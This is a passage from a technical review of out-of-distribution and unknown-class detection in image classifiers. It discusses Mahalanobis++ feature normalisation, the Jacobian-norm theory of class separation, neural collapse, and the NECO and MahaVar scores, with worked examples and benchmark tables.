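Müller and Hein found similarly uneven results between networks. With the Mahalanobis distance, the transformer SwinV2-B had a false-positive rate of 58.2% on the NINCO images, compared with only 31.3% for ViT-B/16, another transformer. SwinV2-B was the more accurate of the two on ImageNet, at 87.1% against 84.5%.

They trace the difference to the feature norm. If each class really were a Gaussian cloud in the 1,024 dimensions that SwinV2-B uses, its feature vectors would all have nearly the same length, close to

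√(|μ_c|² + sum of the variances)

Müller and Hein sampled artificial features from the fitted Gaussians, and their norms varied little, as the Gaussian model predicts. The norms of real features varied far more, both within and between classes, except in the ViT, where they varied about as little as predicted.

An example with two features shows how varying norms can make the distance misleading. Class 1 has the mean (10, 0), with a variance of 25 in the first feature and 1 in the second, so its vectors differ much more in length than in direction. Class 2 has the mean (0, 10) and variances of 1 and 25. The shared covariance is the average of the two class covariances, so each feature has a variance of 13. For the MLS, the class weight vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

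| Input | Features | MLS | Mahalanobis distance | Squared distance after scaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical known | (10, 2) | 10 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| Long known | (18, 0) | 18 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Short unknown | (3, 3) | 3 | 4.5 | 0.59 |
| Long unknown | (10, 10) | 10 | 7.7 | 0.59 |

A threshold that lets the long known input pass also accepts the short unknown one, although its direction is exactly halfway between the classes. The MLS errs the other way. It gives the short unknown input the lowest score but can't distinguish the long one from a typical known input. (The last column takes the scaled class means to be (1, 0) and (0, 1) and omits the new variance, which would divide all four values by the same number.)

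By construction, the average distance of the training images from their own class means equals the number of features, which is 1,024 in SwinV2-B. A vector of zeros has a distance of μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c from class c. If this is below the threshold for even one class, the system accepts the zero vector and everything near it. Müller and Hein tested this in SwinV2-B by changing the lengths of the unknown images' vectors but not the known ones. Doubling the lengths brought the false-positive rate to zero. When the vectors were half their original length or shorter, including length zero, the system accepted all the unknown images.

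This also explains the earlier finding that the Mahalanobis distance fails on supposedly easy images such as a plain black square. Such images activate the network weakly, so their feature vectors tend to be short. SwinV2-B accepted more than a tenth of the images for 10 of 17 types of artificial image, and a ViT trained with CLIP, a method that learns from images and their captions, did so for 14.

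### Mahalanobis++

Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before computing the class means, the covariance and the distances, so the norm no longer directly affects the score. In SwinV2-B, this also made the classes' distributions more similar in shape, as the shared covariance requires. A measure of how far individual class variances depart from the shared ones fell from 0.26 to 0.12. The known test images that the system wrongly rejected came from 728 of the 1,000 classes instead of 634, so the errors were spread more evenly.

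Müller and Hein tested 44 publicly available ImageNet models. The table gives false-positive rates on NINCO for some of them. The two ViT-B/16 models differ only in the last stage of their training.

| Model | Accuracy | MLS | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 87.1% | 38.6% | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 88.2% | 31.5% | 34.6% | 18.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 78.6% | 69.9% | 61.0% |
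| ViT-B/16, augreg | 84.5% | 45.4% | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg2 | 85.1% | 54.6% | 69.8% | 45.9% |
| Average of all 44 | 84.4% | 55.2% | 53.8% | 42.9% |

Normalising lowered the false-positive rate, averaged over five collections of unfamiliar images, in 41 of the 44 models. It also removed all the failures on artificial images in the three networks for which Müller and Hein give detailed results. Mahalanobis++ also beat the other direction scores. On NINCO, their average false-positive rates were 53% for a plain cosine score, 55% for NNGuide and 62% for nearest neighbours. In all but two models, none of these scores beat Mahalanobis++. Since all four use directions, the advantage probably comes from the covariance, which describes the changes of direction that are normal within a class.

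Two of the three exceptions are ViTs trained with "augreg", a tuned combination of image augmentation and regularisation. Their feature norms hardly vary, so normalising has little to correct. The augreg2 model was fine-tuned from the same pretrained network with a different learning rate and different augmentations. It was more accurate, but its norms varied widely and the unnormalised distance did much worse. The cause is therefore the training, not the architecture. Müller and Hein leave open why augreg has this effect.

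Later papers have also adopted normalisation, partly for numerical reasons. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses it because the covariance matrix is hard to invert reliably if the features vary mostly in one direction.

Normalising feature vectors also helps methods that model features differently. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, train a small extra network, without labels, to estimate how common a feature vector is among the training images. They point out that a perfect photograph of a cat could look rare merely because its feature vector is unusually long. Normalising helped most with images very unlike the training data. On a ResNet-50, their method had an AUROC of 98% against textures, but only 72% to 82% against three collections of nature and scene photographs, where the energy score reached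 84% to 91%. Good results on images very unlike the training data are therefore weak evidence that a method can detect unseen classes.

### Unknown images with long vectors

The Mahalanobis distance tends to accept short vectors, which would do little harm if unknown inputs had long ones. Müller and Hein found no consistent pattern in vector length. The long vectors of unknown natural images mentioned earlier appeared in models both with and without pretraining on larger collections. In SwinV2-B, however, a large share of the NINCO images had comparatively short vectors, and these were the ones that the unnormalised distance accepted.

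The long vectors contradict the general claim, made in the study that introduced the negative-aware norm, that unfamiliar inputs have smaller norms. Müller and Hein say that this claim rests mostly on "strong over-training and simple networks", and that scores based on the norm may need special training. Their plots don't isolate over-training as the cause, but the difference in norm between familiar and unfamiliar inputs seems to depend on the individual network. It also had opposite signs in the vision transformer used for PostMax and in van den Bergh and colleagues' ResNet-50.

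Short unknown vectors make the MLS better at rejecting unknown classes and the unnormalised Mahalanobis distance worse, while long ones have the opposite effect.

### Which networks favour keeping the norm

Normalisation doesn't have to be all or nothing. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, divide each feature vector by a power of its length:

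new vector = f / |f|^β

Dividing a feature vector f by |f|^β keeps its direction and changes its length to |f|^(1 − β). With β = 0, vectors of length 16 and 4 keep their lengths. With β = 0.5, their lengths become 4 and 2, and with β = 1, both become 1. Negative values of β widen the gap between the two lengths.

The best β varied widely with the network and the unknown images. Janiak and colleagues choose β from known images alone, using the number of directions in which neighbouring feature vectors differ and how quickly the variance of features within classes falls from the most variable direction to the least.

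On 12 vision transformers, the average false-positive rate was 37.2% without normalisation, 36.0% with full normalisation and 35.3% with the chosen β. Full normalisation lowered the rate in ten of the 12 models. It raised the rate by about three points in the other two, which were ViTs pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. For these two, the chosen β gave almost the same results as no normalisation.

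The evidence on logits is less consistent. In Müller and Hein's tests over the five collections, the MLS did better than the MSP on 33 of the 44 models, and ten of the 11 exceptions had been trained on ImageNet alone. In Janiak and colleagues' tests, the MLS did better on only five of the 12 transformers. It was 15 points ahead on one ViT and ten points behind on a model pretrained with CLIP. On the DeiT3 models pretrained on the larger ImageNet, the MLS did better in the first study and the MSP in the second, possibly because the studies used different versions of the models.

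These are mostly tests of OOD detection. Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge compared scores on the bird, car and aircraft sets of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, using ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch. The table gives the AUROC in percent for standard cross-entropy training with Mixup, which adds blends of two images to the training data. The first number is for the easy unknown classes and the second for the hard ones.

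| Dataset | MLS | PostMax | NNGuide | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 70.2 / 63.7 | 73.1 / 62.9 | 59.4 / 59.7 | 52.5 / 54.0 |
| Cars | 87.4 / 77.8 | 86.4 / 77.1 | 81.4 / 74.8 | 63.4 / 65.0 |
| Aircraft | 84.4 / 78.4 | 80.7 / 73.9 | 77.5 / 79.1 | 79.2 / 78.9 |

The MLS beat nearest neighbours in five of the six tests, by more than 20 points on the easy cars test. When the researchers trained the same architecture with a supervised contrastive loss, which works on normalised features and pulls images of the same class together, nearest neighbours beat the MLS in five of the six. So a direction score seems to need classes that are compact in direction, which cross-entropy training on a small collection doesn't guarantee.

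The norm is therefore most worth keeping in networks trained from scratch with cross-entropy on a modest number of classes, such as the small CIFAR networks and these ResNet-50s. For large off-the-shelf ImageNet models, discarding it is usually better, at least with the Mahalanobis distance. Augreg ViTs are an exception, but normalising their features does little harm. On NINCO, it worsened the results of the two Augreg ViTs by less than five points each, while leaving the features of SwinV2-B unnormalised worsened its result by 27 points.

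## How separating the known classes changes the unknown class during training

All the rejection scores described so far depend on unknown inputs landing in parts of feature space that known inputs rarely reach. Training has to bring this about without any unknown inputs. In *Understanding Open-Set Recognition by Jacobian Norm and Inter-Class Separation*, Park, Park and colleagues (2022) propose that it does so by pulling the feature vectors of each known class together and pushing different classes apart. In their theory, the pulling makes feature vectors less sensitive to small changes in a known image, while the pushing makes them more sensitive in the space between the classes, where unknown inputs may lie.

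### Sensitivity along a path between two classes

The Jacobian norm measures this sensitivity. The Jacobian is a table with one row for each feature and one column for each pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which that feature changes as that pixel value changes. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

Jacobian norm at x = √(sum over features i and pixels j of (∂f_i/∂x_j)²)

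With two pixels, two features and the rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), the norm is 5.

A simple case is an image with one pixel, whose value runs from −1 to 1, and a network with one feature. Class 1 covers the values from −1 to −0.5 and class 2 those from 0.5 to 1. Values in between belong to no known class. Before training, the feature equals the pixel value, so its slope is 1 everywhere. The slope here is the Jacobian norm. Suppose training gives every image of class 1 the feature −3 and every image of class 2 the feature 3, so that the slope inside each class falls to 0. Between the classes, the feature has to rise from −3 to 3 over a gap of width 1, so its average slope there is 6. An unknown image in the gap may now have a much higher Jacobian norm than any known image, although training never used it.

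Real images have thousands of pixel values, but a straight path between two of them behaves similarly. Take an image x₀ from one class and an image x₁ from another. The blend x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁ fades from the first image to the second as t goes from 0 to 1, and its feature vector traces a path of length

length = ∫ from 0 to 1 of |d f(x_t)/dt| dt

This path can't be shorter than the straight-line distance between its ends. If two classes lie far apart in feature space and the feature vector barely changes inside either of them, it must cover most of that distance on the stretch between them. The average Jacobian norm on that stretch is at least the distance covered in feature space divided by the length of the stretch in pixel space.

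This lower bound holds without special assumptions, but it doesn't prove that training raises the Jacobian norm. An untrained network may already turn the straight path into a long, winding curve. If the curve is 8 long and its ends are 2 apart, training could move the ends 6 apart and straighten the curve, which would shorten it. Park and colleagues exclude this case by assumption.

### The assumptions and the theorem

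The theory assumes that each known class fills a connected region of pixel space with some volume, and that any straight path between two classes passes through the open region, meaning all of pixel space outside the known classes. This seems reasonable, because a blend of two photographs is usually meaningless. It also assumes that the feature vector is a smooth, bounded function of the image. Two further assumptions describe what happens when training pushes two known classes apart:

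- The straight-path assumption (2b in the latest version of the paper) is that every straight path between the two classes gets strictly longer in feature space, counting only its part in the open region.
- The no-decrease assumption (2c) is that no stretch of any smooth path between them gets shorter in the open region, whether the path is straight or curved.

Proposition 1 covers the pulling of images toward their class's prototype, a learned vector that serves as the class weight vector. If training reduces the distance between the prototype and every image of the class to zero, any path through the class shrinks to length zero in feature space. The proof is meant to show a stronger result, that every entry of the Jacobian approaches zero throughout the class.

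That proof has a gap. It estimates a feature's slope from its change over a small step and keeps that step fixed throughout training, although a good estimate may need a smaller step as training goes on. In the one-pixel example, the feature 3 + 0.01 sin(100x) stays within 0.01 of the prototype 3, but its slope reaches 1. The feature 3 + 0.001 sin(10,000x) stays within 0.001, but its slope reaches 10. The conclusion holds if the distance to the prototype reaches exactly zero, because the feature is then constant. It also holds if something limits how sharply the features can bend, as in a smooth network of fixed size whose weights stay bounded.

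Theorem 2 extends the argument from paths to regions. Within the known classes, pulling minimises the Jacobian norm, as in Proposition 1. In the open region, pushing two classes apart strictly increases the integral of the Jacobian norm, which is its total over the whole region. The proof of the increase goes as follows:

1. Choose a direction in which a straight line can run from one class to the other. Because both classes have volume, a whole bundle of parallel lines does so.
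2. By the straight-path assumption, each of these lines gets longer in feature space.
3. By the no-decrease assumption, the Jacobian norm doesn't fall anywhere else in the open region.
4. Adding up the contributions of all lines gives a larger total than before.

The assumptions already contain most of this conclusion. The no-decrease assumption applies to arbitrarily short stretches in any direction, so it implies that pushing the classes apart never lowers the Jacobian norm at any point of the open region. The straight-path assumption adds that the norm rises somewhere on every line between the classes. The theorem adds only that the total over the whole region strictly increases. Park and colleagues defend the no-decrease assumption with measurements along blended images. These show a higher norm in the middle of the path, but they don't show that the norm never falls at any point as the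 classes separate.

Pulling and pushing also conflict at the edge of a class. In a smooth network, the Jacobian norm changes gradually between nearby images. If pulling lowers it all the way to the edge of a class, it also lowers it just outside, which violates the no-decrease assumption. The theorem avoids this conflict by treating the two effects separately, but ordinary training combines them.

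Corollary 3 restates the result for all known classes together: pulling minimises their Jacobian norm. Corollary 4 splits the total over the open region into two factors:

total = (volume of the region S) × (average Jacobian norm in S)

S is the part of the open region where the Jacobian norm is above zero. Since the total increases, S must grow, the average norm in S must increase, or both. Suppose the feature in the one-pixel example rises from −3 to 3 over only half of the gap, with a slope of 12, so the total is 0.5 × 12 = 6. If training pushes the classes out to −6 and 6, the total becomes 12. The feature could then rise over the whole gap at the same slope, or over the same half at a slope of 24.

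According to the corollary, if some unknown inputs lie in S, pushing also brings more of them into S or raises their Jacobian norm. This doesn't follow from the theorem, because the increase could happen anywhere in the open region. Almost all of that region consists of meaningless pixel patterns, and photographs of unseen birds or cars fill a tiny part of it. Experiments are needed to determine whether the stretching reaches those photographs.

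### Measurements during training

Park and colleagues used the older benchmarks, citing limited computing resources. Most of their measurements come from networks trained with their own marginal one-vs-rest loss, which is meant to separate classes more strongly than cross-entropy. Networks trained with cross-entropy showed the same trends.

Jacobian norms separated known from unknown images only after training, although the two groups overlapped more on SVHN and TinyImageNet. Park and colleagues attribute the overlap to weaker separation between the known classes, for instance because images of different classes vary less in these datasets.

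The theory predicts that the Jacobian norm falls for known inputs. In practice, pulling and pushing interfere with each other, and the norm rose for both known and unknown inputs. The first version of the paper also reports that the norm stayed higher for the unknown class. The experiments therefore support a gap between the two groups, but not the predicted fall for known inputs.

Along straight paths between images from two known classes, the norm was larger in the middle than at the ends, as expected. To see when the gap opens, Park and colleagues tracked several quantities during training. They measured cluster quality with the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread within classes to the distance between them, and the separation of known from unknown inputs with the AUROC.

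| Quantity | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Spread within classes relative to distance between them | Settles | Stable |
| Distance between known classes | Rises | Still rising |
| Gap in Jacobian norm | Rises slowly | Rises fastest |
| AUROC | Rises most | Still improving |

If the ratio of spread to distance stays the same while the distance grows, the spread must grow too. That may be one reason the Jacobian norm of known inputs rose instead of falling.

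The Jacobian gap also cannot explain much of the gain in AUROC, which came early in training, before most of the gap had opened. The gap is a more plausible cause of the slower improvement later on. During training, the AUROC and the gap were strongly but not linearly correlated, and Park and colleagues conclude that the gap is only one of several factors. The correlation is also weak evidence of cause, since many quantities improve together as a network trains.

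Comparing networks trained on different selections of known classes partly avoids that problem. Networks with a larger Jacobian gap tended to have a higher AUROC. This relationship was strong on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, less strong on CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, and weak on SVHN. Park and colleagues attribute the weak relationship on SVHN to AUROC values that were already near their maximum.

The theory also predicts a larger gap when there are more known classes, because training has more pairs to push apart (six for four classes, 190 for 20). The gap did tend to grow with the number of classes. It may not grow when an added class resembles the unknown ones, because training then makes the network less sensitive around images like theirs. The familiarity hypothesis also predicts that more known classes help, so this trend doesn't favor the Jacobian account over it.

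### Evidence from decision boundaries

Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, found a similar pattern, though they did not study unknown classes. They measured the volume element, which is how much the network enlarges a small patch of input space. The volume element is the product of the stretching factors in different directions, while the Jacobian norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. If two stretching factors change from 2 and 2 to 10 and 0.1, the Jacobian norm rises from 2.8 to 10, but the volume element falls from 4 to 1. Evidence about one measure therefore supports claims about the other only indirectly.

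The researchers blended a handwritten 7 into a 6 and, for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, a horse into a frog. At the start of training, the volume element for the digits varied without a clear pattern along the path between the two images. By the end of training, it was large near the decision boundary and small near the real images. In the ResNet-34, the contrast was strongest in the last block of layers. Replacing its smooth activation functions with ReLU gave qualitatively similar results.

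Blends of two images are unrealistic, so Zavatone-Veth and colleagues also used artificially generated, ambiguous digits. The volume element was larger on average for these than for ordinary test digits. This is the closest of their experiments to a test on unknown classes, though the ambiguous digits were designed to lie between known classes.

The networks also enlarged areas near incorrect decision boundaries, but not the areas between three correctly classified images of the same class. This stretching seems to depend on where the network has drawn its boundaries, not on where training data is missing. An unknown class is then likely to get a high Jacobian norm if its images fall near a boundary, such as fox images between cats and dogs. If a wolf image falls well inside the dog region, the network may be no more sensitive to small changes in it than to small changes in a dog image.

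The late growth of the Jacobian gap may have a parallel in ReLU networks, which divide the input space into flat-sided regions. The Jacobian is constant within each region. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) describes a late phase of training in which these regions migrate towards the decision boundary and become much denser there than elsewhere. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) connects the drop in regions near the training data to weight decay, finding that networks trained with stronger weight decay typically have fewer regions locally. Having more regions makes the Jacobian change more often but doesn't necessarily make its norm larger, so the two effects are similar mainly in when and where they occur.

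### The training loss as a rejection score

The Jacobian norm would be inconvenient as a rejection score because calculating it exactly normally takes one backward pass through the network for each feature, or 128 passes per image in the standard small network. The paper's first version gives this amount of computation, along with the other factors that help to separate unknown inputs, as reasons for choosing a different score.

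Park and colleagues instead use the training loss. A new input has no true label, so the system computes the loss as if the predicted label were correct and rejects the input if the loss is too high. In one set of tests, they set the threshold to reject 10% of the validation images, which requires no examples from unknown classes.

With ordinary cross-entropy, this would add nothing new. The loss for the predicted label is −log(MSP), so it ranks inputs exactly as the MSP does. The one-vs-rest loss gives each class a separate probability p between 0 and 1, and these need not add up to one. Its usual form is

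loss = −log(p of the predicted class) − (sum over the other classes of log(1 − p))

Here are three inputs to a network with three known classes:

| Input | Class probabilities | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Typical known | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Unlike every known class | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.82 |
| Resembles two known classes | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.82 |

A threshold of 1 accepts the typical input and rejects the other two. The largest probability alone would miss the input that resembles two classes.

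Park and colleagues argue that the loss reflects the Jacobian norm as well as the distance to the nearest prototype, and they report that the loss and the Jacobian norm are positively correlated across inputs. But the loss has no Jacobian term, so two images with the same feature vector have the same loss, however quickly the features change around each image. If this score rejects unknown inputs well, that shows their feature vectors differ from those of known inputs. The Jacobian norm may simply tend to be high where the loss is high.

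*DUO* (2026) uses sensitivity itself as a score for OOD detection, but in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. It adds noise to an image, shifts the result slightly back and forth in several random directions, and records how an intermediate layer responds. The score adds up the strongest patterns in these responses and averages over different noise samples. This avoids computing the full Jacobian, and the same approach could work in a classifier. However, *DUO* doesn't test the theory of Park and colleagues, because that theory is about what happens when training pushes classes apart.

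### Augmentation, weight decay and self-supervision

If separating the known classes makes unknown inputs stand out, training techniques that separate those classes better should widen the Jacobian gap. Park and colleagues tested three such techniques.

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images. Without it, the network pulls together and pushes apart only a limited set of images, and the researchers expect the resulting gap to be negligible.

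Weight decay strengthens the push between classes less directly, by keeping raw feature vectors short. Their model scales every feature vector to length 1 before comparing it with the prototypes, so the gradient that adjusts the cosine between a vector and a prototype is inversely proportional to the vector's length before scaling. An image whose raw vector has length 4 therefore gets a gradient 2.5 times as strong as one whose raw vector has length 10 in the same direction. Too much weight decay shrinks every feature vector to zero.

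The same scaling links the Jacobian norm to the feature norm. If a small change in the image moves the raw vector sideways by 1, a vector of length 10 turns by about 0.1 radians and one of length 4 by about 0.25. The shorter vector has the higher Jacobian norm after scaling, even if both raw vectors are equally sensitive. Where unknown inputs have shorter raw vectors than known ones, the difference in length may therefore explain part of the gap in Jacobian norm. It can't explain all of it, because Park and colleagues report the same trends for cross-entropy networks without the scaling.

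The self-supervised task is to predict whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which gives the network more groups to separate. The task can also do harm, because it treats all upright images as one class, whatever they show, and so may draw the prototypes of the original classes together. Park and colleagues gave the task a weight of 0.1 in the loss and found that it helps only if the weight is below 1.

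All three techniques widened the Jacobian gap and raised the AUROC in the experiments. The table shows the average AUROC and closed-set accuracy over the five benchmarks for a Wide ResNet, a standard convolutional network.

| Training | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 80.7% | 88.6% |
| One-vs-rest loss with scaled features and a margin | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| The same with weight decay | 84.0% | 89.4% |
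| With weight decay and augmentation | 89.6% | 93.2% |
| With weight decay, augmentation and self-supervision | 90.9% | 93.9% |

(The paper prints identical results for the fourth row and for a different combination of components, so one of the two is probably a mistake.)

Weight decay on its own added almost nothing, raising the AUROC on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet but lowering it on the other three benchmarks. But leaving either weight decay or augmentation out of the full model lowered the average AUROC from 90.9% to 86.2% or less. Weight decay apparently needs the other techniques to be useful, which doesn't follow from the argument about stronger gradients.

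Accuracy rose along with the AUROC in most of these steps. The improvements fit the Jacobian theory, but they also fit the simpler view that a better classifier has better features, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

### What the Jacobian norm leaves unexplained

Park and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their theory. The stretched region S doesn't cover the whole open region, and they can't say which unknown inputs it includes. A network can also separate known from unknown inputs even when their Jacobian norms are the same.

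The one-pixel example can show both cases. Suppose the feature stays at −3 up to a pixel value of −0.1, rises to 3 at 0.1 and then stays there. The slope is 30 during the rise, but an unknown image with a pixel value of 0.3 has a slope of 0 and a feature of 3, the same as an image of class 2. No score based on the feature or its slope can reject it. Now suppose the feature instead stays at 0 for pixel values between −0.25 and 0.25 on its way from −3 to 3. An unknown image in that range also has a slope of 0, but its feature is 3 units from either class, so it is easy to reject.

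The reverse can happen too. If the feature climbs evenly across the gap, an image with a pixel value of 0.45 has a slope of 6 and a feature of 2.7, which is close to class 2. Corollary 5 of the paper concludes that the gap in Jacobian norm separates unknown inputs from known ones in feature space. These cases are a reason to doubt that conclusion, because the Jacobian norm measures how fast a feature vector changes, not where it is.

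The classifier's output may not reveal unknown inputs even when they end up elsewhere in feature space. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz and colleagues attribute this to the near-zero class weights discussed earlier, which suppress the contribution of unusual features to the logit. Under their attenuation hypothesis, a score should therefore use the features both before and after multiplication by the weights.

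Their score joins the feature vector and its entry-by-entry product with the predicted class's weights into one list. It then compares this list with the average list of correctly classified training images of that class:

similarity = ½ × (1 + cosine between the two lists)

The score is the product of the similarity and the largest logit, which is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the earlier example with the class weights (1, 1, 0), the known features (4, 4, 0) and the unknown features (4, 4, 6) have the same logit. If the class average equals the known input, the joined lists are (4, 4, 0, 4, 4, 0) and (4, 4, 6, 4, 4, 0). The similarity is 1 for the known input and 0.9 for the unknown one, so their scores differ even though their logits are the same. Removing either half of the list made the method worse in tests on ImageNet networks.

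The attenuation hypothesis is compatible with the Jacobian theory. The stretching may move an unknown input away from the known classes, but if the input moves mainly along features that don't affect the predicted class's logit, neither the MLS nor the MSP will change much.

Larger experiments also suggest that better training does not always widen the gap between known and unknown inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ImageNet versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained, using 21 OOD detection methods and eight test sets. Detection improved with accuracy at first, but declined once advanced training recipes pushed accuracy beyond the baseline. These recipes may separate the classes less cleanly than their accuracy suggests, or they may stretch the space between classes in ways that existing scores don't detect. Measuring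 the Jacobian norm in such networks would help distinguish these explanations.

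## Unknown inputs when the known classes collapse to points

If training continues long after the network classifies every training image correctly, the pull within classes and the push between them approach a limit that Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, named neural collapse. They trained three common types of network on seven image collections, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, and observed four tendencies:

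- The feature vectors of each class shrink to a single point, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common average, become equally long and spread out evenly, with the same angle between every pair.
- The class weight vectors line up with these centred class means.
- The network assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

The angle depends only on the number of known classes, K. Scale the centred class means to length 1. They add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. Written out, that squared length has K terms equal to 1 and K(K − 1) terms equal to the cosine between two classes, which gives

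K + K(K − 1) × cosine = 0, so cosine = −1/(K − 1)

The angle between any two class directions is 120 degrees for three classes, about 101.5 degrees for six and 90.6 degrees for 100. No arrangement of K directions keeps every pair further apart, and this one needs at least K − 1 feature dimensions.

Neural collapse describes the features of training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse failed even on ordinary test images in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, so it can't be assumed for unknown classes. Suppose three collapsed classes have the weight vectors (1, 0, 0), (−0.5, 0.87, 0) and (−0.5, −0.87, 0), which lie in a plane and leave the third feature unused. Neural collapse then allows an unknown input to land at (0, 0, 10), where all three logits are zero and the MSP is 1/3, the minimum, despite the long feature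 vector. It also allows one to land at (10, 0, 0), where it looks like a perfect example of class 1.

### Unknown features at right angles to the known classes

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) argue in *NECO* that unknown inputs tend towards the favourable case. They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and tracked the cosine between each class mean and the average feature vector of unknown images. The cosines became small, so the class means were nearly at right angles to that average.

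A small cosine between the average unknown input and the class directions doesn't guarantee small cosines for individual inputs. In the three-class example, the unknown inputs (4, 0, 1), (−2, 3.46, 1) and (−2, −3.46, 1) average to (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to every class direction, yet each input is only 14 degrees from a class direction. Exact orthogonality is also implausible in a ResNet, whose features are never negative. Two such vectors are perpendicular only if they share no active features, so the average unknown image would have to activate none of the features that any known class uses.

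The NECO score measures how much of a feature vector lies in the space that the known classes occupy:

NECO score = |P f| / |f|

P projects the vector onto the directions in which the training features vary most. The score is 0 for (0, 0, 10) and 0.97 for (4, 0, 1). The score does not depend on the vector's length, but for vision transformers Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply it by the largest logit, which makes it depend on length again.

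Collapse and orthogonality together provably give the average unknown vector a score of exactly zero, while every known input scores above zero. The proof doesn't cover individual unknown inputs. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

| Network | Known classes | Unfamiliar images | MSP | MLS | NECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.1 | 85.4 | 86.6 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 92.1 | 93.7 | 95.9 |
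| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 70.3 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 77.3 | 77.2 | 88.6 |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 92.1 | 92.8 | 95.2 |

With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, NECO scored 11 points higher than the MSP on house numbers but five points lower on CIFAR-10, whose animals and vehicles resemble the known classes. This is the expected result if unrelated images fall outside the space of the known classes and similar ones fall inside it. The transformer did well on the same test, but Ben Ammar and colleagues started from a network pretrained on a much larger version of ImageNet, which probably contained the classes treated as unknown.

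### MahaVar and the variance of class distances

Collapse also affects an input's distances to all the other classes. A known input should be close to one class mean and far from the rest, while an unknown input may be at a similar distance from all of them. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, found this pattern in the Mahalanobis distances of normalised features and turned it into a score:

MahaVar score = −(smallest class distance) + α × (variance of the distances to all classes)

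The constant α sets the weight of the variance. The effect is easiest to see with ordinary squared distances. In the three-class example, the feature vectors below all have length 1.

| Input | Squared distances | Smallest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, at the mean of class 1 | 0, 3, 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Known, turned 30° towards class 2 | 0.27, 2, 3.73 | 0.27 | 2 |
| Unknown, tilted 30° out of the plane from class 1 | 0.27, 2.87, 2.87 | 0.27 | 1.5 |
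| Unknown, halfway between classes 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Unknown, perpendicular to the plane | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |

The smallest distance can't separate the second input from the third, but the variance can. The variance, in turn, can't separate the fourth input from the known ones. For evenly spread class means of length R and a centred feature vector v of length 1, it equals

variance = 4R² |P v|² / (K − 1)

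where P projects onto the space spanned by the class means. This is the square of the NECO ratio for the centred vector, times a constant. In the ideal arrangement, the variance therefore adds the same information as NECO, and neither can reveal an unknown input that lies within that space.

Kim and Yoon's theorem allows for incomplete collapse. It assumes evenly spread class means and requires every known input to lie within a distance ε of its class mean, where ε is less than half the distance between two means. A known input then has a higher variance than an unknown one if the cosine between the unknown input and every class mean is between −c and c, where

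c = (R − ε) / √(K − 1)

With 100 classes, R close to 1 and ε = 0.1, c is about 0.09, so the unknown vector must be between about 85 and 95 degrees from every class mean. The theorem covers unknown inputs that resemble no known class, which are usually easier to detect.

A corollary removes the condition on the angles but assumes that known inputs deviate from their class means only within the space spanned by those means. Under this assumption, no unknown input can have a higher variance than a known one, and the two variances are equal if the unknown input lies in that space. Kim and Yoon call the assumption an idealised limit. They tested a weaker version, that known inputs on average have a larger part of their feature vector in that space than unknown inputs do, and it held in all 22 combinations of network and dataset that had at least as many features as classes.

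On ImageNet, MahaVar had an average AUROC of 88.6% over three networks, compared with 87.8% for Mahalanobis++, the normalised distance it builds on. On the hard ImageNet set of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, MahaVar reached 73.0% and Mahalanobis++ 71.5%. The variance alone averaged only 59.9%. The gain over Mahalanobis++ was about 1.2 points for a ResNet-50 and a Swin transformer, but 0.3 points for a ViT, whose 768 features are too few for 1,000 evenly spread classes. The ViT's smaller gain fits the theory, although three networks are a small sample.

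### Did tuning inflate the gain?

Kim and Yoon chose α with a validation set of unfamiliar images. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) shows how such tuning can exaggerate a method's results. Researchers usually check a tuned score on new images from the same unfamiliar dataset, which detects overfitting to individual images but not to the dataset as a whole. For example, tuning on photographs of plants might produce a score that treats images near the class "daisy" as likely to be unfamiliar, which doesn't help detect photographs of textures.

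Lee and Kang tuned each score on half of an unfamiliar dataset and tested it on the other half. They then repeated the test after tuning the score only on the other datasets. They call the difference in AUROC the inflation. The table shows averages, in percent, over 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures.

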